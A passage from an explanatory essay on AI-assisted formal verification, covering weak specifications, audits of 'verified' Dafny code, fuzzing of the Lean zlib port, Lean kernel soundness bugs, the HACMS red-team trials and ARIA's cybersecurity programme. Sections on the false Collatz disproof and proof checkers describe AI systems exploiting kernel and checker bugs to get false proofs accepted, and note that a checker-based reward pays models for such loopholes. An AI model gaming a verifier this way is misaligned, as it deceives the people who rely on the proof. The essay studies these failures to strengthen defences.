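A valid proof does not show that the specification captures what people want, or that the proof checker, compiler and runtime have no errors.

### Specifications that allow wrong answers

Suppose someone specifies that the array program's result must be at least as large as every element, but forgets to require that it be one of the elements. A program that starts with m at 1000, then goes through the whole array and raises m to any larger element it finds, meets this specification. Dafny accepts the program, even though it returns 1000 for [5, 3, 7].

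Few programmers would write that program, but many beginners start m at 0. Their program works for any array that contains a positive number, but returns 0 for [−5, −3]. The full specification exposes this error, because 0 is not an element of the array, but the shortened one doesn't, and neither do tests that use only positive numbers.

Such omissions are easy to miss because a reader tends to picture the intended result and check that the specification allows it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two arrays share. It requires every element of the result to occur in both arrays and forbids repetitions. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. To rule out that program, the specification must also require every shared element to appear in the result, which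 takes one more character in Dafny.

Sometimes the request is ambiguous. If a user asks for a program that removes duplicates, the correct output for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could be [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of the 2, or [1, 3, 4], with none. A formal specification has to require one of these, and checking the proof does not show whether it is the one the user meant.

A specification may also leave out a whole kind of requirement. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura describes an encryption library that gives the right outputs but takes slightly different amounts of time depending on the secret key. An attacker who measures the time can learn something about the key. A specification that only relates outputs to inputs does not rule this out, so someone has to think of timing and add a requirement for it.

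### How often "verified" means very little

The audit by Vempaty and colleagues shows how far a high acceptance rate can mislead. They reproduced a system in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and then has it translated into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, they collected ten programs for each problem in three sets of programming exercises:

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
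|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any condition on the result | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs tied to a separately defined specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The instructions probably explain this. The example program in them had a list of test cases instead of an "ensures" line. During verification, Dafny assumes the test cases pass, and it checks them only when the program runs. So for most of these programs, Dafny proved only that they stop and do not read past the end of an array, not that their answers are right.

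On HumanEval, 92.6% of the programs passed the standard tests, but only 77.4% passed a stricter set. Dafny had accepted 1,625 programs and only 1,270 passed the stricter tests, so at least 355 verified programs were wrong.

For the 1.9% figure, Vempaty and colleagues counted a program as tied to a specification if one of its "ensures" lines mentions a condition defined in a separate specification file. A program that instead states a good requirement directly, for example that the result is twice the input, would fail this test, so a missing tie does not prove that the certificate is empty. A program could also pass by mentioning a condition that is always true. The 94.7% of accepted programs without any condition on the result are stronger evidence of empty certificates, because there was no statement about the answer to prove.

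Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report such results rather than the system they reproduced. They had found the same weakness in their own system. In an early internal audit, about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted were not tied to the specification. They added an automatic check that rejects such components and takes less than a hundredth of a second for each one.

The check improved the form of the specifications but could not guarantee their content. On a set of basic Rust exercises, Vempaty and colleagues' system produced 1,080 fully verified programs, of which 124 (11.48%) failed tests the system had never seen. On the LeetCode part of VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed. Faulty specifications are one possible cause, but Vempaty and colleagues warn that the translation from Dafny to Rust could also have introduced errors, or the tests could have been wrong.

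These failure rates could also understate the problem, since a correct program can be verified against a specification that an incorrect program could also satisfy. On VeriContest, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of their specifications passed when Vempaty and colleagues checked them. In the rest, the model had misstated either the inputs the program must handle or the outputs it may return, so the proof did not establish that the program was correct.

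### Testing the specification

Xie and colleagues tested whether a specification accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones, and this test does not require a finished program. Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, proposes making the wrong outputs by altering correct ones, then counting how many the specification rejects.

For the array [5, 3, 7], the correct output is 7. The full specification rejects wrong outputs such as 1000, 3 and 0. Without the condition that the result be an element of the array, it still rejects 3 and 0 but accepts 1000.

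Running such a test is hard because a condition about all possible values cannot be executed like ordinary code. Lahiri and his colleagues developed symbolic methods that evaluate these conditions for a given input and output. The methods found three wrong labels and two copying errors among specifications that people had already labelled by quality. They also caught the empty list in the example of common elements.

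The test depends on choosing wrong answers that a programmer or a language model might plausibly give, such as the 0 for an array of negative numbers, not just easy ones like 1000. Someone also has to supply the correct outputs. If that person also wrote the specification and misunderstood the task, the test will confirm the misunderstanding.

For this reason, Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right, and that tools should make the most of each question they ask. His system TiCoder has a language model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree. If the task is to find the elements two lists share, some candidates might return [2, 2] for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], and others [2]. The system asks the user whether [2, 2] is right and discards the candidates that give the other answer. In a study with 15 professional developers,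 the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small, and the user's answers produce only tests, which are much weaker than a full specification, but they do settle the cases where a misunderstanding is likely.

Review is also easier when there are fewer specifications. Lahiri describes a tool that infers invariants for a whole data structure, such as the rule that a list always stays sorted. He says one well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for single functions.

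Another way to get a readable specification is to write a slow program that is obviously correct. De Moura suggests that a person and a model write this program together. The model then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result. For the array, the slow program could sort the elements and return the last one. This works well when a simple method exists, although a reader still has to check that the simple program does the right thing.

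Using an old program as the specification is riskier. Runtime Verification rewrote a piece of C code from an operating-system kernel in Rust and compared the two versions until no differences remained. The engineers then found that a value both versions computed was wrong. A proof that the new program matched the old one would have guaranteed that it kept the error. This risk matters for plans to replace existing infrastructure, because most of it has no formal specification.

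### lean-zip: what the theorem covers

A verified Lean version of the data-compression library zlib has undergone an unusually thorough attack. The original zlib is written in C and built into a great many systems. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, had AI agents produce the Lean version with little human guidance. The agents ran on Claude, which had no special training in proving theorems.

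According to de Moura, the agents first wrote a readable Lean program for the compression format and ran it on zlib's existing tests. They then stated and proved theorems about it. Finally, they began a faster version, to be proved equivalent to the readable one. CC (2026) counts about 660 Claude sessions and 653 accepted code changes between February and April 2026 in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*.

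The main theorem is about a round trip. In simplified notation, it is:

decompress(compress(d, level)) = d

This holds for every compression level and every sequence of bytes d shorter than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes). No amount of testing could establish this for all such sequences. The AI needed some size limit to complete the proof and chose one that was large enough. The limit has nothing to do with compression. Lean's slides from June 2026 show a later version in which the caller sets the limit.

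However, a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged also satisfy the equation. The theorem does not require the compressed data to be smaller than the original, or to follow the zlib format so that other programs can read it. The agents also proved facts about parts of the library, such as the codes it uses for frequent symbols, but the evidence that the library works with other software comes largely from the tests.

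The theorem also covers only data that the library compressed itself. Most programs that decompress files receive them from elsewhere, and an attacker can send a file that no compressor would produce. In *Lean*, a talk in March, de Moura (2026) summed up the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." That is a fair description of the round trip, apart from the size limit, but it would be misleading for the library as a whole.

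A specification can stay closer to the format. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a newer format. Zstandard compression relies on a table of states, and the published standard explains how to build it from symbol frequencies. Language models proved that the program always builds a table of the right size, that each symbol gets the right number of states, and that no entry leads outside the table. They also proved that for every symbol in use and every possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there. A fast decompressor has to rely on these facts, which programmers normally record only in comments, if at all.

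These theorems describe what the table must look like, so they would rule out many errors that a round-trip theorem allows. But they cover one component, and the finished decompressor is ten times slower than the standard tool. The models needed about 20 minutes and a small part of a $20 monthly subscription, though they had to change the program to make the proof easier.

### 105 million attempts to break it

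kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend-long attack on lean-zip. The blogger first removed all theorems and documentation from the code, so that the AI agent carrying out the attack would not know anyone had verified it and give up early. He also removed the optional links to the original C library, to make sure that the agent would test only Lean code. The agent was again Claude.

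The agent mainly used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watches for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including compression, decompression and archive unpacking. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib. In total, the library ran 105,823,818 times.

The verified code had no memory errors. Memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for some data, are among the most dangerous flaws in C programs because an attacker can often use them to take control of the program. The agent called the library one of the most memory-safe it had analysed.

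It's unclear how much of this result is due to the proofs. The fuzzers mostly produced damaged or malicious files, which the round-trip theorem does not cover. The agent, which did not know about the theorems, credited Lean's type system. Lean checks that each array access stays within bounds, or requires a proof that it does, even in programs with no further specification. An unverified Lean version might therefore have done almost as well. The fuzzers also checked for crashes and memory errors rather than wrong output, so they did not test the round trip itself rigorously.

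The agent did find two bugs outside the verified code. The more serious one was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs to obtain memory and read files. To store n bytes, the runtime adds a small constant to n and reserves that much memory. If n was close to the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to a small number. The runtime then reserved too little memory and copied the data into it anyway, overwriting whatever came next. A malicious archive of 156 bytes was enough to trigger this.

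The bug affected every version of Lean up to that point, and potentially any Lean program that lets outsiders influence how much it reads. A proof in Lean could not have exposed it, because such proofs assume that the runtime works. The release notes of Lean (2026) record a fix on 14 April that makes the program stop with an error message instead. The developers added similar checks in other places where the runtime reserves memory.

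The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that unpacks archives. An archive records the size of each file it contains, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking that number against the size of the archive. A tiny archive with a recorded file size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) could therefore crash it. The standard unzip program does this check first. Nobody had proved anything about this part of lean-zip, so the proofs had not failed here either.

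As kirancodes.me notes, researchers saw the same pattern in 2011 when they tested CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. They found no bugs in its verified optimisation steps but some in the unverified part that reads the program. This is encouraging for verification, since the proofs held for the code they covered. CC draws a less comfortable conclusion, that vulnerabilities move elsewhere. Attackers will look for weaknesses just outside the proof, and a user who hears that a library is verified may not know where the proof ends.

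Even specialists can disagree about the boundary between verified and unverified code. Cryspen, a company that sells verified cryptographic software, wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. Symbolic Software (2026), which had already reported five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, replied that it had found three bugs in the verified part. Its account is one side of a bitter dispute, which a buyer without expertise in formal verification would have little chance of settling.

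### When the logic and the running program disagree

In September 2026, Trail of Bits published a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that relied on a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code. The two gave different answers for one text operation when the input was extreme.

A proof normally uses only the logical definition, so the disagreement doesn't affect it. But Lean also has an optional shortcut that runs the compiled code and accepts its answer as a fact. The fake proof used the shortcut to establish that a piece of text was not empty, and the logical definition to establish that the same text was empty. The theorem followed from this contradiction.

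The kernel was sound, and the shortcut introduced the extra axiom that exposed the proof. Lean's developers fixed a related memory problem about three hours after the report and the disagreement five days later. Such errors are not new, and a participant in a December 2025 discussion remarks that the shortcut is well known for them (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025).

Mathematicians can protect themselves by rejecting proofs that use the shortcut. This doesn't protect users of verified software, because they run the compiled program. Suppose a program uses the faulty operation, and someone proves it correct from the logical definition, without the shortcut. The proof is valid and its list of assumptions is clean, but for an extreme input, the running program may still do something the theorem rules out.

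### A false proof that the kernel accepted

The kernel can be wrong too. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Mathematicians believe this is true, but nobody has proved it. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and the list of assumptions contained nothing unusual.

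Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a missing check in the kernel and used the same flaw to prove a contradiction. De Moura's team had a fix ready within an hour. According to his postmortem, quoted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the mistake was in the kernel's code, not in the logical rules the code is meant to follow.

Less than a week earlier, the release notes of Lean (2026) had announced a fix for a different kernel flaw, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes another, which was still present in a version from August. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found such bugs in many other proof assistants, including Isabelle.

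An honest author is unlikely to run into these flaws. In the Collatz case, the error got through only because the proof's definitions were sent straight to the kernel, bypassing Lean's normal interface, which would have caught it. But proof checkers are attractive mainly because they are supposed to make the author's honesty irrelevant. When a checker's verdict is the training reward, a model is rewarded for exploiting loopholes in the checker as well as in the specification. De Moura wrote that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are very good at exploiting kernel bugs.

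Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, warns of the consequences for official certification. The highest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for security products, requires a mathematical proof that the design matches its specification. Any such proof in Lean would be in doubt until someone rechecked it with a corrected kernel. Rechecking takes only computer time, and a proof written in good faith will almost always pass. A weak specification is much harder to repair, because someone first has to notice what is missing from it.

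Dafny and Verus are more exposed to this kind of error because they rely on a solver's result. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced check in cvc5, another widely used SMT solver, that could have invalidated proofs about certain cryptographic programs. People could at least examine the Collatz disproof line by line until somebody found the step that made no sense, but there may be nothing comparable to examine when a solver wrongly reports success.

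### Checking the checker

The usual defence is to check the same proof with an independent version of the kernel, so that a false proof must exploit a flaw in both to be accepted. Lean can export the proof in a simple format for the second kernel to read. Chris Bailey wrote one such kernel, nanoda, in Rust. A public website runs these kernels on a shared collection of difficult cases, and any disagreement points to a bug in one of them.

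The Collatz disproof also passed a second checker, nanoda, by exploiting a separate bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed. The version it passed was a week out of date. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Brossard concludes that a second check was not enough in this case. De Moura's postmortem is more favourable, noting that the attack needed two different bugs and that an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped it. Both are right, and together they suggest that a second checker makes deception harder but has to be kept current, since a capable model can search for several flaws at once.

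A second checker also helps less if it shares the first one's design. The kernel lean4lean, written in Lean itself, had the same flaw as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. In the later case the Lean project described, the official kernel accepted a faulty definition that kernels with a different design rejected.

It also matters where the check takes place, because a Lean project can include code that runs inside Lean during the check, and malicious code of this kind can interfere with the kernel directly. For proofs from untrusted sources, Lean's developers therefore recommend a tool called comparator, which works from the exported proof. Comparator was enough to stop the attack Hulin found, but not the Collatz disproof. According to Lean's release notes, some flaws survive the export, so users also need an external checker. After the Collatz case,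 the developers released a corrected version, which Lean (2026) dates 28 July, and promised in its notes to invest in more independent checkers and more thorough testing.

A stronger defence is to prove the checker itself correct. The specification would be the rules of Lean's logic, and the theorem would be that the checker accepts a proof only if every step follows those rules. This is the long-term aim of lean4lean. A completed proof would have ruled out the Collatz flaw, because it broke those rules. The flaw in lean4lean shows that nobody had yet proved that part of it correct.

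A proof that the checker is correct still has to be checked. If the checker does this itself, a flaw could lead it to accept a false proof of its own correctness, so it is better to use a different checker. Lean also cannot prove that its own rules are free of contradictions, because Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can do so. People have to rely on mathematical arguments from outside the system and on years of use in which no contradiction has turned up.

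A verified kernel would also leave the compiler and the runtime unverified, and the bugs involved in lean-zip and Trail of Bits' fake proof were in those parts. One option is to bypass them. Amazon uses a program verified in Lean that adds random noise to statistics to protect people's privacy. According to the slides from Lean, a purpose-built translator converts the program instead of Lean's compiler, so users have to trust the translator. A more thorough option is to prove that the machine code does what the Lean program does. The blog ImperialViolet describes an attempt at this using Amazon's mathematical model of a processor. The proofs worked for tiny functions, but neither the blogger nor several language models could get them to work for anything larger.

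## Can AI-written proofs harden critical infrastructure?

The best evidence that proofs can protect real machines comes from a programme in which people, not AI, wrote the proofs. In 2012, DARPA, the American military's research agency, started the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which tested whether verified software could keep hackers out of drones, helicopters and ground vehicles.

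### Attacking a helicopter

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), by the programme's managers, starts from a threat model, which states what an attacker can do. The attackers knew the whole design and had all the source code but had no physical access to the vehicle. HACMS also assumed the hardware worked correctly. It concentrated on remote attacks because a single attacker can use them against many vehicles at once.

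A red team of professional hackers first spent six weeks on the unmodified vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. While a small quadcopter was in the air, the hackers told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control of the aircraft.

Engineers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a new language that rules out memory errors, producing about 80,000 lines of code. They proved that the whole system is free of memory errors and drops every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. They also proved that the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message the quadcopter receives. These properties are far weaker than a full specification of the flight software, but they block the usual ways attackers get in. The red team spent another six weeks with the source code but could not disrupt the quadcopter by radio.

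Few real systems consist entirely of verified code, so for the next, harder test the engineers added a camera application that ran on ordinary Linux. They isolated it from the flight-critical software with seL4, a verified operating-system core, or microkernel, that controls what every other program can reach. They then gave the red team administrator rights inside the Linux part. The hackers could run anything there, but in six weeks they could not break out or affect the flight. During one flight, they attacked from inside the quadcopter and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying.

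The same design worked on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019), a later in-flight attack used rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attack compromised some subsystems but could not affect the helicopter's safe operation.

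The red team's own account, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is more mixed. It credits the engineers with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but adds that vulnerabilities remained at the end. The red team got around one aircraft's geofence, a verified monitor meant to keep it inside a set area. They could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its software relied on a poor model of how fast it could slow down. In other cases, engineers who were not experts in the tools believed they had guarantees that the tools did not provide. The programme had also excluded much of communications security early on, and the finished vehicles had weaknesses there.

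Fisher and colleagues report that in the final demonstration, malware could not make the helicopter leave its permitted area. Draper Laboratory reports a geofence failure but does not name the aircraft, so both accounts may be right. Most of the failures Draper lists were wrong specifications or models, which better proofs would not have fixed.

### What the human proofs cost

DARPA funded HACMS partly because two verified systems, seL4 and the C compiler CompCert, already existed. ARIA uses the same two to show how much work proofs took before AI. Its figures are roughly right, but they include work beyond the proofs.

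ARIA puts the effort for seL4's 9,300 lines of code at about 27 person-years. Of those lines, 8,700 are in C and 600 are in assembly language, and the original proof covers 7,500 of the total. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, estimates about 25 person-years in total, including design, documentation and programming. Fisher and colleagues count two person-years for the design and the program, 11 for the proof, and nine for improving the verification tools. ARIA's figure is therefore more than twice the effort for the proof alone, and a new project could reuse many of the tools.

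ARIA says CompCert took six person-years and 100,000 lines of proof in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. *Compiler verification for fun and profit* (Leroy, 2014) reports the same totals, but only 54% of the lines are proof scripts. The rest include the compiler, the definition of the languages and the statements to be proved. An earlier version of CompCert took three person-years and 42,000 lines.

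Fisher and colleagues compare these two with other verified systems:

| System | Lines | Person-years | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 of code, 480,000 of proof | 13, with design | 227 processor cycles to pass a message, against 206 for an unverified rival |
| CompCert compiler, earlier version | 42,000 in total | 3 | Compiled programs 12% slower than with the GCC compiler at its second optimisation level |
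| FSCQ file system | 24,000 in total | Under 5 | 80% of a simple unverified file system |
| CertiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 | Less than twice as slow on most tests |
| SHA-256/HMAC cryptography | 407 of code, 14,400 of proof | Not given | Equal to an OpenSSL version |
| Quark web browser | 5,500 in total | 0.5 | 24% slower |

This count of the seL4 proof is much higher than Trustworthy Systems' 200,000 lines, presumably because the team later proved more about the kernel, including that it enforces access rights and that the compiled code matches the C source.

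Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why the seL4 microkernel took so much more work than the CompCert compiler. First, a compiler has a short specification (the compiled program must behave as the source program does), while a microkernel needs a longer one. Second, a compiler works in separate passes, each with its own proof, while the parts of a microkernel depend on one another. Language models can do much of the proof work in both cases, but people would still need to review the microkernel's long specification carefully.

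Verifying changes also took a lot of work. Klein et al. (2014) redesigned how seL4 chooses which task to run next, to shorten its worst-case response time. The new design relied on an invariant that every task in the waiting queue is ready to run, and the change affected almost every part of the kernel that deals with scheduling. Proving the new design correct took nine person-months. Some other improvements were still unverified when the paper was published. If AI could reduce the work such updates require, operators would have less reason to choose between verified software and up-to-date software.

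### ARIA's £20 million test

ARIA published its cybersecurity call in May 2026 to find out whether AI can make this kind of protection practical at scale. It plans to fund three to six "blue teams" with about £2.5–3.5 million each. They will build software components and prove their main security properties, and AI has to be central to the work. A red team will receive £2–3 million to attack the results, and no organisation may do both jobs.

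The teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify a component for six weeks, the red team attacks it for one week, and the last week is for reviewing the attack and choosing the next target. ARIA chose short cycles because it expects the models to improve quickly, so a fixed two-year plan would not be ambitious enough. Its budget guidance reflects the same expectation. A typical team would have two to four people but could spend an average of £200,000 on computing in each cycle, or £1.4 million over seven cycles, which is around half of a grant.

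ARIA's attackers get one week per cycle to attack three to five systems at once, while those in HACMS had six weeks for each assessment. ARIA's attackers can watch the blue teams throughout the building phase and prepare their attacks, and ARIA expects them to use AI heavily. Even so, surviving that week would be weaker evidence of security than surviving the HACMS tests, unless AI has made the attackers several times faster.

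The teams must publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can inspect them. They keep the rights to the software, but if they have not moved towards deploying or selling it within 12 months of the project's end, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights to someone else or require an open-source release.

The first applications were due on 1 July 2026, and projects were to begin on 1 September, which would put the first week of attacks in mid-October. ARIA says it will name the successful applicants in the coming months. It still accepts applications from further blue teams and reviews them in quarterly batches, though it may fund none in a given batch. The HACMS tests therefore remain the best available guide to how well such components withstand attack.

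### A verified front door for servers

One example target in the call is SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to and control remote computers. Nearly all servers rely on it, so a flaw in an SSH server can give attackers full control of millions of machines. ARIA suggests verifying at least the part that handles incoming data before and during login, which it calls the SSH boundary.

The threat model is an attacker on the internet who has no account and can send any bytes to the server. The attacker may try to corrupt the server's memory, make it track the login stage incorrectly, or get in without permission.

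The specification requires the server to process each input as the SSH standards prescribe or reject it. No malformed input may cause a memory error. The server may move from one stage of the protocol to the next only as the standards allow, and may open a session only after an authorised user has completed a valid login.

A simplified server shows how to prove the last requirement. It has three states: connected, encrypted and logged in. The invariant is that whenever the state is "logged in", the client has proved that it is an authorised user. This is true at the start because the state is "connected". The proof then shows that the invariant still holds after each type of message in each state, as the tank's invariant did after each cycle.

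Suppose the programmer uses the same code for the server and the client. A client that receives the message "login succeeded" should switch to "logged in". A server should send this message but never act on it. With the shared code, the server does act on it, so an attacker who sends the message gets in without a password. Tests with ordinary clients miss this mistake because those clients never send the message. The proof must cover this case too, and it fails there because nothing shows that the client has proved its identity. Such mistakes are realistic. ARIA cites earlier work by Poll and Schubert, who found that even mature SSH programs could violate parts of the standard.

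The specification must also hold regardless of when events occur. An operating system can interrupt a program at almost any moment with a signal, for example to report that a login has taken too long. If the signal arrives while the program is halfway through updating its memory, the code that handles the signal may run on inconsistent data. Testers can easily miss an error that appears only if the interruption falls within a few millionths of a second. A proof has to cover every possible moment, which makes signal handling one of the hardest parts of the target.

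The proof would assume that the encryption routines and the operating system are correct. The team could reuse HACL\* and EverCrypt, two encryption libraries that already have proofs. Researchers have also built verified parsers and verified designs for secure connections. No existing system covers the parser, both stages of the protocol and the timing of events in a single proof. ARIA's most ambitious version is a complete server that administrators could install in place of their current one.

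Even a perfect proof would not prevent every intrusion. If an attacker steals an administrator's key, the server accepts it, as the specification requires. If a company forgets to remove a former employee from the list of authorised users, that person can still log in.

### In service, in testing and on paper

CompCert is the clearest case of a verified system in service. According to the CompCert project, the compiler was qualified in March 2026 for an onboard computer in ATR 42 and 72 airliners, the first time developers of critical avionics software could count their choice of compiler towards certification. This took years. Fisher and colleagues had already described work on using CompCert in aviation in 2017.

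HACMS has also spread slowly. DARPA says that parts of the American government and the defence and commercial industries have adopted its tools. Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* reports that Congress told the defence department to study formal methods after the programme. Thirteen years after the programme began, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* reported plans for a trial on military drones.

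People wrote the proofs of seL4 and CompCert, and the AI-written examples are at an earlier stage. Lean-zip and the Zstandard decompressor are only partly verified, and Tan's work on the cryptographic code used in Signal has produced only preliminary results. No AI-written proof has yet been through a published test as demanding as the one on the helicopter. AI may shorten the years of proof work, but it will not by itself shorten certification, flight trials or purchasing.

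### Can software favour the defender?

ARIA argues that attackers have the advantage only because of how people build software today. A defender must secure every entry point, because an attacker needs only one chain of flaws. But an attack on code works by finding an input that puts a program in a state its designers never intended. If a proof shows that the program meets its specification, and the specification rules out every such state, then no such input exists, and even an attacker with a much better AI system could not find one.

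Verification differs from most other defences because even a very intelligent attacker cannot find a counterexample to a true theorem, whereas a stronger attacker can often defeat a better filter or a more careful review. The HACMS results support this argument, since the hackers knew the whole design and still could not break out of the Linux partition.

However, the argument covers only what ARIA calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist entirely of sending data to a system and exploiting its code. It excludes four other routes:

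- **Social engineering:** a criminal tricks an employee into revealing a password.
- **Misconfiguration:** the software works correctly, but someone has given too many people access.
- **Supply-chain compromise:** an attacker tampers with a component before the customer receives it.
- **Physical side channels:** an attacker learns a secret by measuring, for instance, how much power a chip uses.

ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. It starts from a European Commission estimate of £5 trillion for 2020 and values a robust defence at a trillion pounds or more a year. For the percentage, it cites two industry reports on security breaches but does not show how it derived a share of costs from them. Even if the share is right, attackers who could no longer exploit code might turn to stolen passwords, which would reduce the saving. ARIA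 replies that defenders could then concentrate their limited resources on the remaining routes, and that each successful attack would cost attackers more.

Verified software can still reduce the damage from some attacks in the other 60–70%. In the last phase of HACMS, Fisher and colleagues considered a disloyal maintenance worker who loads malware and a supplier who delivers a camera with malware already installed. Neither attack involves a flaw in the verified code. But seL4 confined the malware, and the verified geofence would override any command to leave the permitted area.

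The same reasoning applies to the water tank. A criminal who tricks an operator into revealing a password can give any command the operator can give. But if the verified program at the valve never opens it when the tank holds more than 98 cubic metres, no matter who gives the command, the criminal cannot make the tank overflow. This works for dangers that someone can state as a simple physical limit. It would not stop the criminal from shutting the valve and leaving customers without water, because the operator must be able to shut it for repairs.

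Attackers can also target the layers below the verified software, such as the compiler and the chip. ARIA therefore wants to extend proofs down through the compiled program to the processor's instructions and eventually to the circuits. For many processors, the only description of what the instructions do is a prose document of hundreds of pages, whose ambiguities show up when two manufacturers read it differently. So even if the set of possible behaviours is finite, it may be hard to write down. The claim that software favours the defender is most convincing for a small component on well-understood hardware, and much less convincing for a whole power station with its staff and suppliers.

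### Old equipment

Power and water companies run old software on equipment they can rarely switch off. Verifying all of it is unrealistic even with AI. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code, because engineers would have to reconstruct its specification and could not choose a design that suits the proof. They also advise against verifying everything, since a good design needs only a small trusted part.

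Their alternative is a "cyber-retrofit", named by analogy with strengthening an old building against earthquakes. Engineers leave the old components in place but enclose them in a structure that limits what the components can do and what can reach them. ARIA similarly asks for components that operators can add at the boundaries of a system without redesigning the rest.

One of its examples uses WireGuard, software that creates encrypted connections between devices. A company could link its pumps, sensors and control rooms through these connections instead of exposing them to the internet, and the old pump controller would need no changes. Another program, the control plane, determines which devices may reach which others and gives them the necessary keys. The proof would show that a device can discover and reach only what the company's policy permits, and that this remains true when the company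 adds a device, replaces a key or withdraws permission. Withdrawing permission matters because an attacker may try to use an old key after its owner has lost access.

The approach protects only against what passes through the boundary. If a technician plugs an infected laptop directly into the pump controller, the verified network cannot help. A permitted command may also trigger a fault in the old controller, unless someone knows of the fault and writes a rule to block that command.

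HACMS also suggests that a retrofit can be a large job. In the first six months, the engineers replaced the quadcopter's processor with a more powerful one. By the end of the first phase, the new version still lacked some of the original's features, including about a fifth of its satellite navigation between set points. A separate box in front of an old controller should be easier to install than a new flight computer, but the operator still has to test it, maintain it and make sure it doesn't block a legitimate command in an emergency.

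Fisher and colleagues also list obstacles that have little to do with technology. One is a shortage of experts: a 2006 study estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 worldwide. AI could help a great deal with this. Another is that software companies have traditionally not had to pay for the damage caused by faults in their software, so they gain little from proofs. The HACMS managers hoped that military buyers would start to demand proofs and that companies would then reuse the skills for products such as insulin pumps. If proofs were cheaper, demanding them would cost less, but someone would still have to do it.

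### Proving code or finding its bugs

Defenders can also use the same advances in AI to find and fix flaws in existing software. ARIA reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla, its maker, rated as highly serious. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it.

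ARIA presents these results as evidence of a growing threat, but they are also a success for defenders, since anyone who maintains software can run the same model on it before attackers do. Bug-finding works on the old code that infrastructure already uses, needs no formal specification or rewriting, and usually results in a small patch. For most software, it will probably improve security more than verification will over the next few years.

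Nobody knows when a search for bugs is finished. The OpenBSD flaw went unnoticed for 27 years despite attention from people who care about security. Ordinary use and testing can also miss a lot. In seL4, student projects and work on a version for another processor had turned up 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification then found another 144. Many were simple typing errors or misreadings of the design, but some could have crashed the system or opened a security hole. A modern AI model would presumably have caught many of them without a proof, so the gap between what searching and verification find may be smaller today.

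Leroy recounts that testers in 2011 ran an automated bug-finder on CompCert, a verified compiler, for about six years of processor time and could not find a case in which its then-current version produced wrong code. The same tool found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

A company that can shut down a plant only once a year may also run vulnerable software for months after a patch appears, and attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. A verified gateway in front of the plant would give some protection during that time. The gateway would need patches too if its specification or trusted base turned out to be wrong, but probably less often.

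Some tools fall between the two approaches. Fisher and colleagues describe Infer, which Facebook built to prove the absence of a few common kinds of error, such as using a reference that points to nothing. It took four hours to analyse all of the company's Android and iPhone code, and less than ten minutes to analyse a single change. Programmers had to address its findings before they could add the change. Such a tool proves far less than Dafny or Lean can, but nobody has to write a specification for each program.

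A full proof looks worthwhile for an SSH server, because the program follows a published standard that rarely changes, any attacker on the internet can reach it, and one proof could protect millions of machines. For a billing program that changes every week and that only employees can use, searching for bugs is likely to be a better use of effort.

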